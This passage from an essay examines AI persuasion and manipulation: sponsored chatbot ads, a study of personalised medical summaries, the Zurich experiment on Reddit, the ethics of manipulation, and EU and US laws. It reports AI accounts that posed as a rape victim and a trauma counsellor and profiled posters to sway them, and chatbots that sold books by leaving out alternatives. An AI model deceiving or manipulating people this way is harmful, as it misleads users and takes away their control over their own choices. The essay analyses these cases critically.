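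According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer with a label, a separate system chooses them, and advertisers cannot alter what the model writes. This makes them closer to the search page, where promotion had almost no effect, than to the persuasive chatbot in the book experiment. In September 2026, OpenAI began testing something closer to a sales conversation. Its *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduces "Sponsored Agents", which let people who click on an ad talk with an agent that a business sponsors. These chats carry an advertising label and stay separate from ChatGPT's own answers, according to the Korean news report *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026). Users at least know who the seller is, unlike readers in the book experiment, but the results with labels in that experiment suggest that disclosure alone may not protect them much.

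### What a personalised summary leaves out

The models that sold books did so partly by writing little about the alternatives. Omissions can also do harm when nobody intends it, because people may not ask about everything they need to know. If someone asks a chatbot whether a blood-thinning drug prevents strokes, a summary fitted to that question might explain the benefit well but leave out the risk of bleeding. Every sentence would be true, but the reader would be worse prepared to decide whether to take the drug.

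Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, tested personalised summaries of medical research on 50 people without medical training. Each person read three summaries written by experts. For three other studies, they asked a chatbot questions and then read a summary it wrote for them. They averaged 9.83 on comprehension questions after the personalised summaries and 9.03 after the expert ones (interval for the difference 0.21 to 1.39). With personalisation, 27 people did better and 13 did worse.

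Personalisation may not explain all of the improvement. The expert summaries always came first, so practice could have helped, and the conversation itself gave people another chance to learn. Of the 13 declines, eight were a single point and five were larger. In some of those cases, the conversation had moved into speculation or away from the main findings. People's ratings of the summaries were unrelated to how well they had understood them, so a reader may be satisfied despite missing something important.

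Chan and colleagues also had five models write summaries with and without information about the reader, and checked the claims automatically. Personalisation lowered accuracy with every model and every method. When GPT-5.2 had a list of facts about the reader, the share of its claims that matched the original study fell from 97.6% to 95.2%. The share of its added explanations with support in the medical literature fell more, from 64.2% to 50.9%. The check used only five short extracts from that literature, so some of the explanations counted as unsupported may have been correct.

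These measures can detect false statements but not omissions, so a summary that never mentioned bleeding could score 100%. The comprehension test is better evidence on omissions, because medical annotators chose its questions to cover each study's purpose and results, and people did better on it after personalisation. However, personalisation could still have removed a side effect that no question covered. A direct test would list in advance the facts that every reader needs and count how many appear in each version.

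### Wrongs that do not depend on success

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum without telling the forum until afterwards. Some accounts posed as people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts.

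In the researchers' draft, the personalised comments changed the poster's mind 18% of the time and the generic ones 17%, so by that measure the profiling made almost no difference. But the profiling was one of the things that angered the forum's moderators, who argued that members had not agreed to be experimental subjects. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish.

The profiling may have been wrong even though it made so little difference. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides, and argues that it is wrong because it takes away people's control over their own choices. This explains why successful manipulation is wrong, but not why a failed attempt is, since a person who resists it keeps control. To condemn the attempt as well, one has to say that it is disrespectful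 because the manipulator treats the person as a mechanism to operate instead of someone to reason with. Profiling is similar to filming someone with a hidden camera, which most people think wrongs the person even if they never find out and nobody uses the pictures.

Critics doubt that manipulation is always wrong. Sarah Buss's *Valuing Autonomy and Respecting Persons* (2005) argues that people can govern their own lives while being manipulated, and that much of ordinary life, including courtship, involves some manipulation. Secrecy is also a doubtful test for wrongful influence. A guilt trip can be manipulative even when everybody can see it, and few people object to soft lighting in a restaurant, though it may affect diners without their noticing. A critic who judges actions by their results can add that a profile harms no one if it changes nothing. On this view, the Reddit experiment was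 at most reckless, because the researchers could not know in advance that the harm would be small.

The profiling alone is defensible to a degree, because the posts were public and any member could have read a stranger's history before replying. But people who mention their age in one discussion and their town in another have not agreed to have a machine combine those details and use them in an argument. The invented identities are harder to defend. A person who takes advice from a trauma counsellor relies on the counsellor being real, so the lie affects how they weigh everything else in the comment.

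The researchers replied that the subject was important, that they had checked each comment by hand and that asking for consent would have spoiled the experiment. The last point is weaker than it sounds, because Salvi and colleagues managed to deceive their readers about the sponsored books with a form of consent. They recruited only people who had agreed in general to take part in studies involving deception, and they explained everything at the end. Such volunteers may behave differently from forum members, which is a scientific drawback. Whether it justifies experimenting on people without asking is a moral question that can't be settled by measuring the size of the effect.

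### Which laws require an effect

Under the EU's AI Act, the effect of a technique matters. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of "materially distorting" behaviour by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". A second ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It requires no hidden technique but has the same threshold of significant harm.

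These thresholds concern harm to particular people, not the average effect across all users. A chatbot that ruined one user in a thousand could meet them even if a trial found no average effect. A slant that moved everyone by 0.4 points probably would not meet them, nor would a sponsored e-book. Under the Act's preamble, common and lawful advertising practices do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. The lender who targets people in financial trouble is more likely to fall under the second ban, if the lender uses AI to select them and the loans cause serious losses.

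The EU's rules on political advertising, which have applied in full since October 2025, hold whether or not an ad or its targeting is effective. They cover messages from political actors, and others that are "liable and designed" to influence a vote or a law. An advertiser may use personal data to target such a message online only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person gave explicit, separate consent. The rules ban profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions or religion, even with consent. That would exclude targeting by party affiliation, as in Tappin and colleagues' experiment. The rules might not cover an assistant that leaned towards one party without any sponsor or campaign behind it.

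American states have mostly regulated what chatbots do:

- California has since 2019 prohibited the use of a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The law turns on intent, so a failed attempt can break it.
- A second Californian law, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts.
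- New York has required similar procedures and regular reminders from AI companions since November 2025.
- Utah bars mental health chatbots from using what people type to choose or customise most advertisements.

None of these rules depends on how much a chatbot changes its users on average. Utah's comes closest to addressing the problem of selection, because it stops a company from using a confession of distress to decide what to sell, whether or not the ad would have worked. The size of the harm can still matter in court. Under California's companion law, a person can sue only if the violation injured them, and it is difficult to prove what a chatbot caused.
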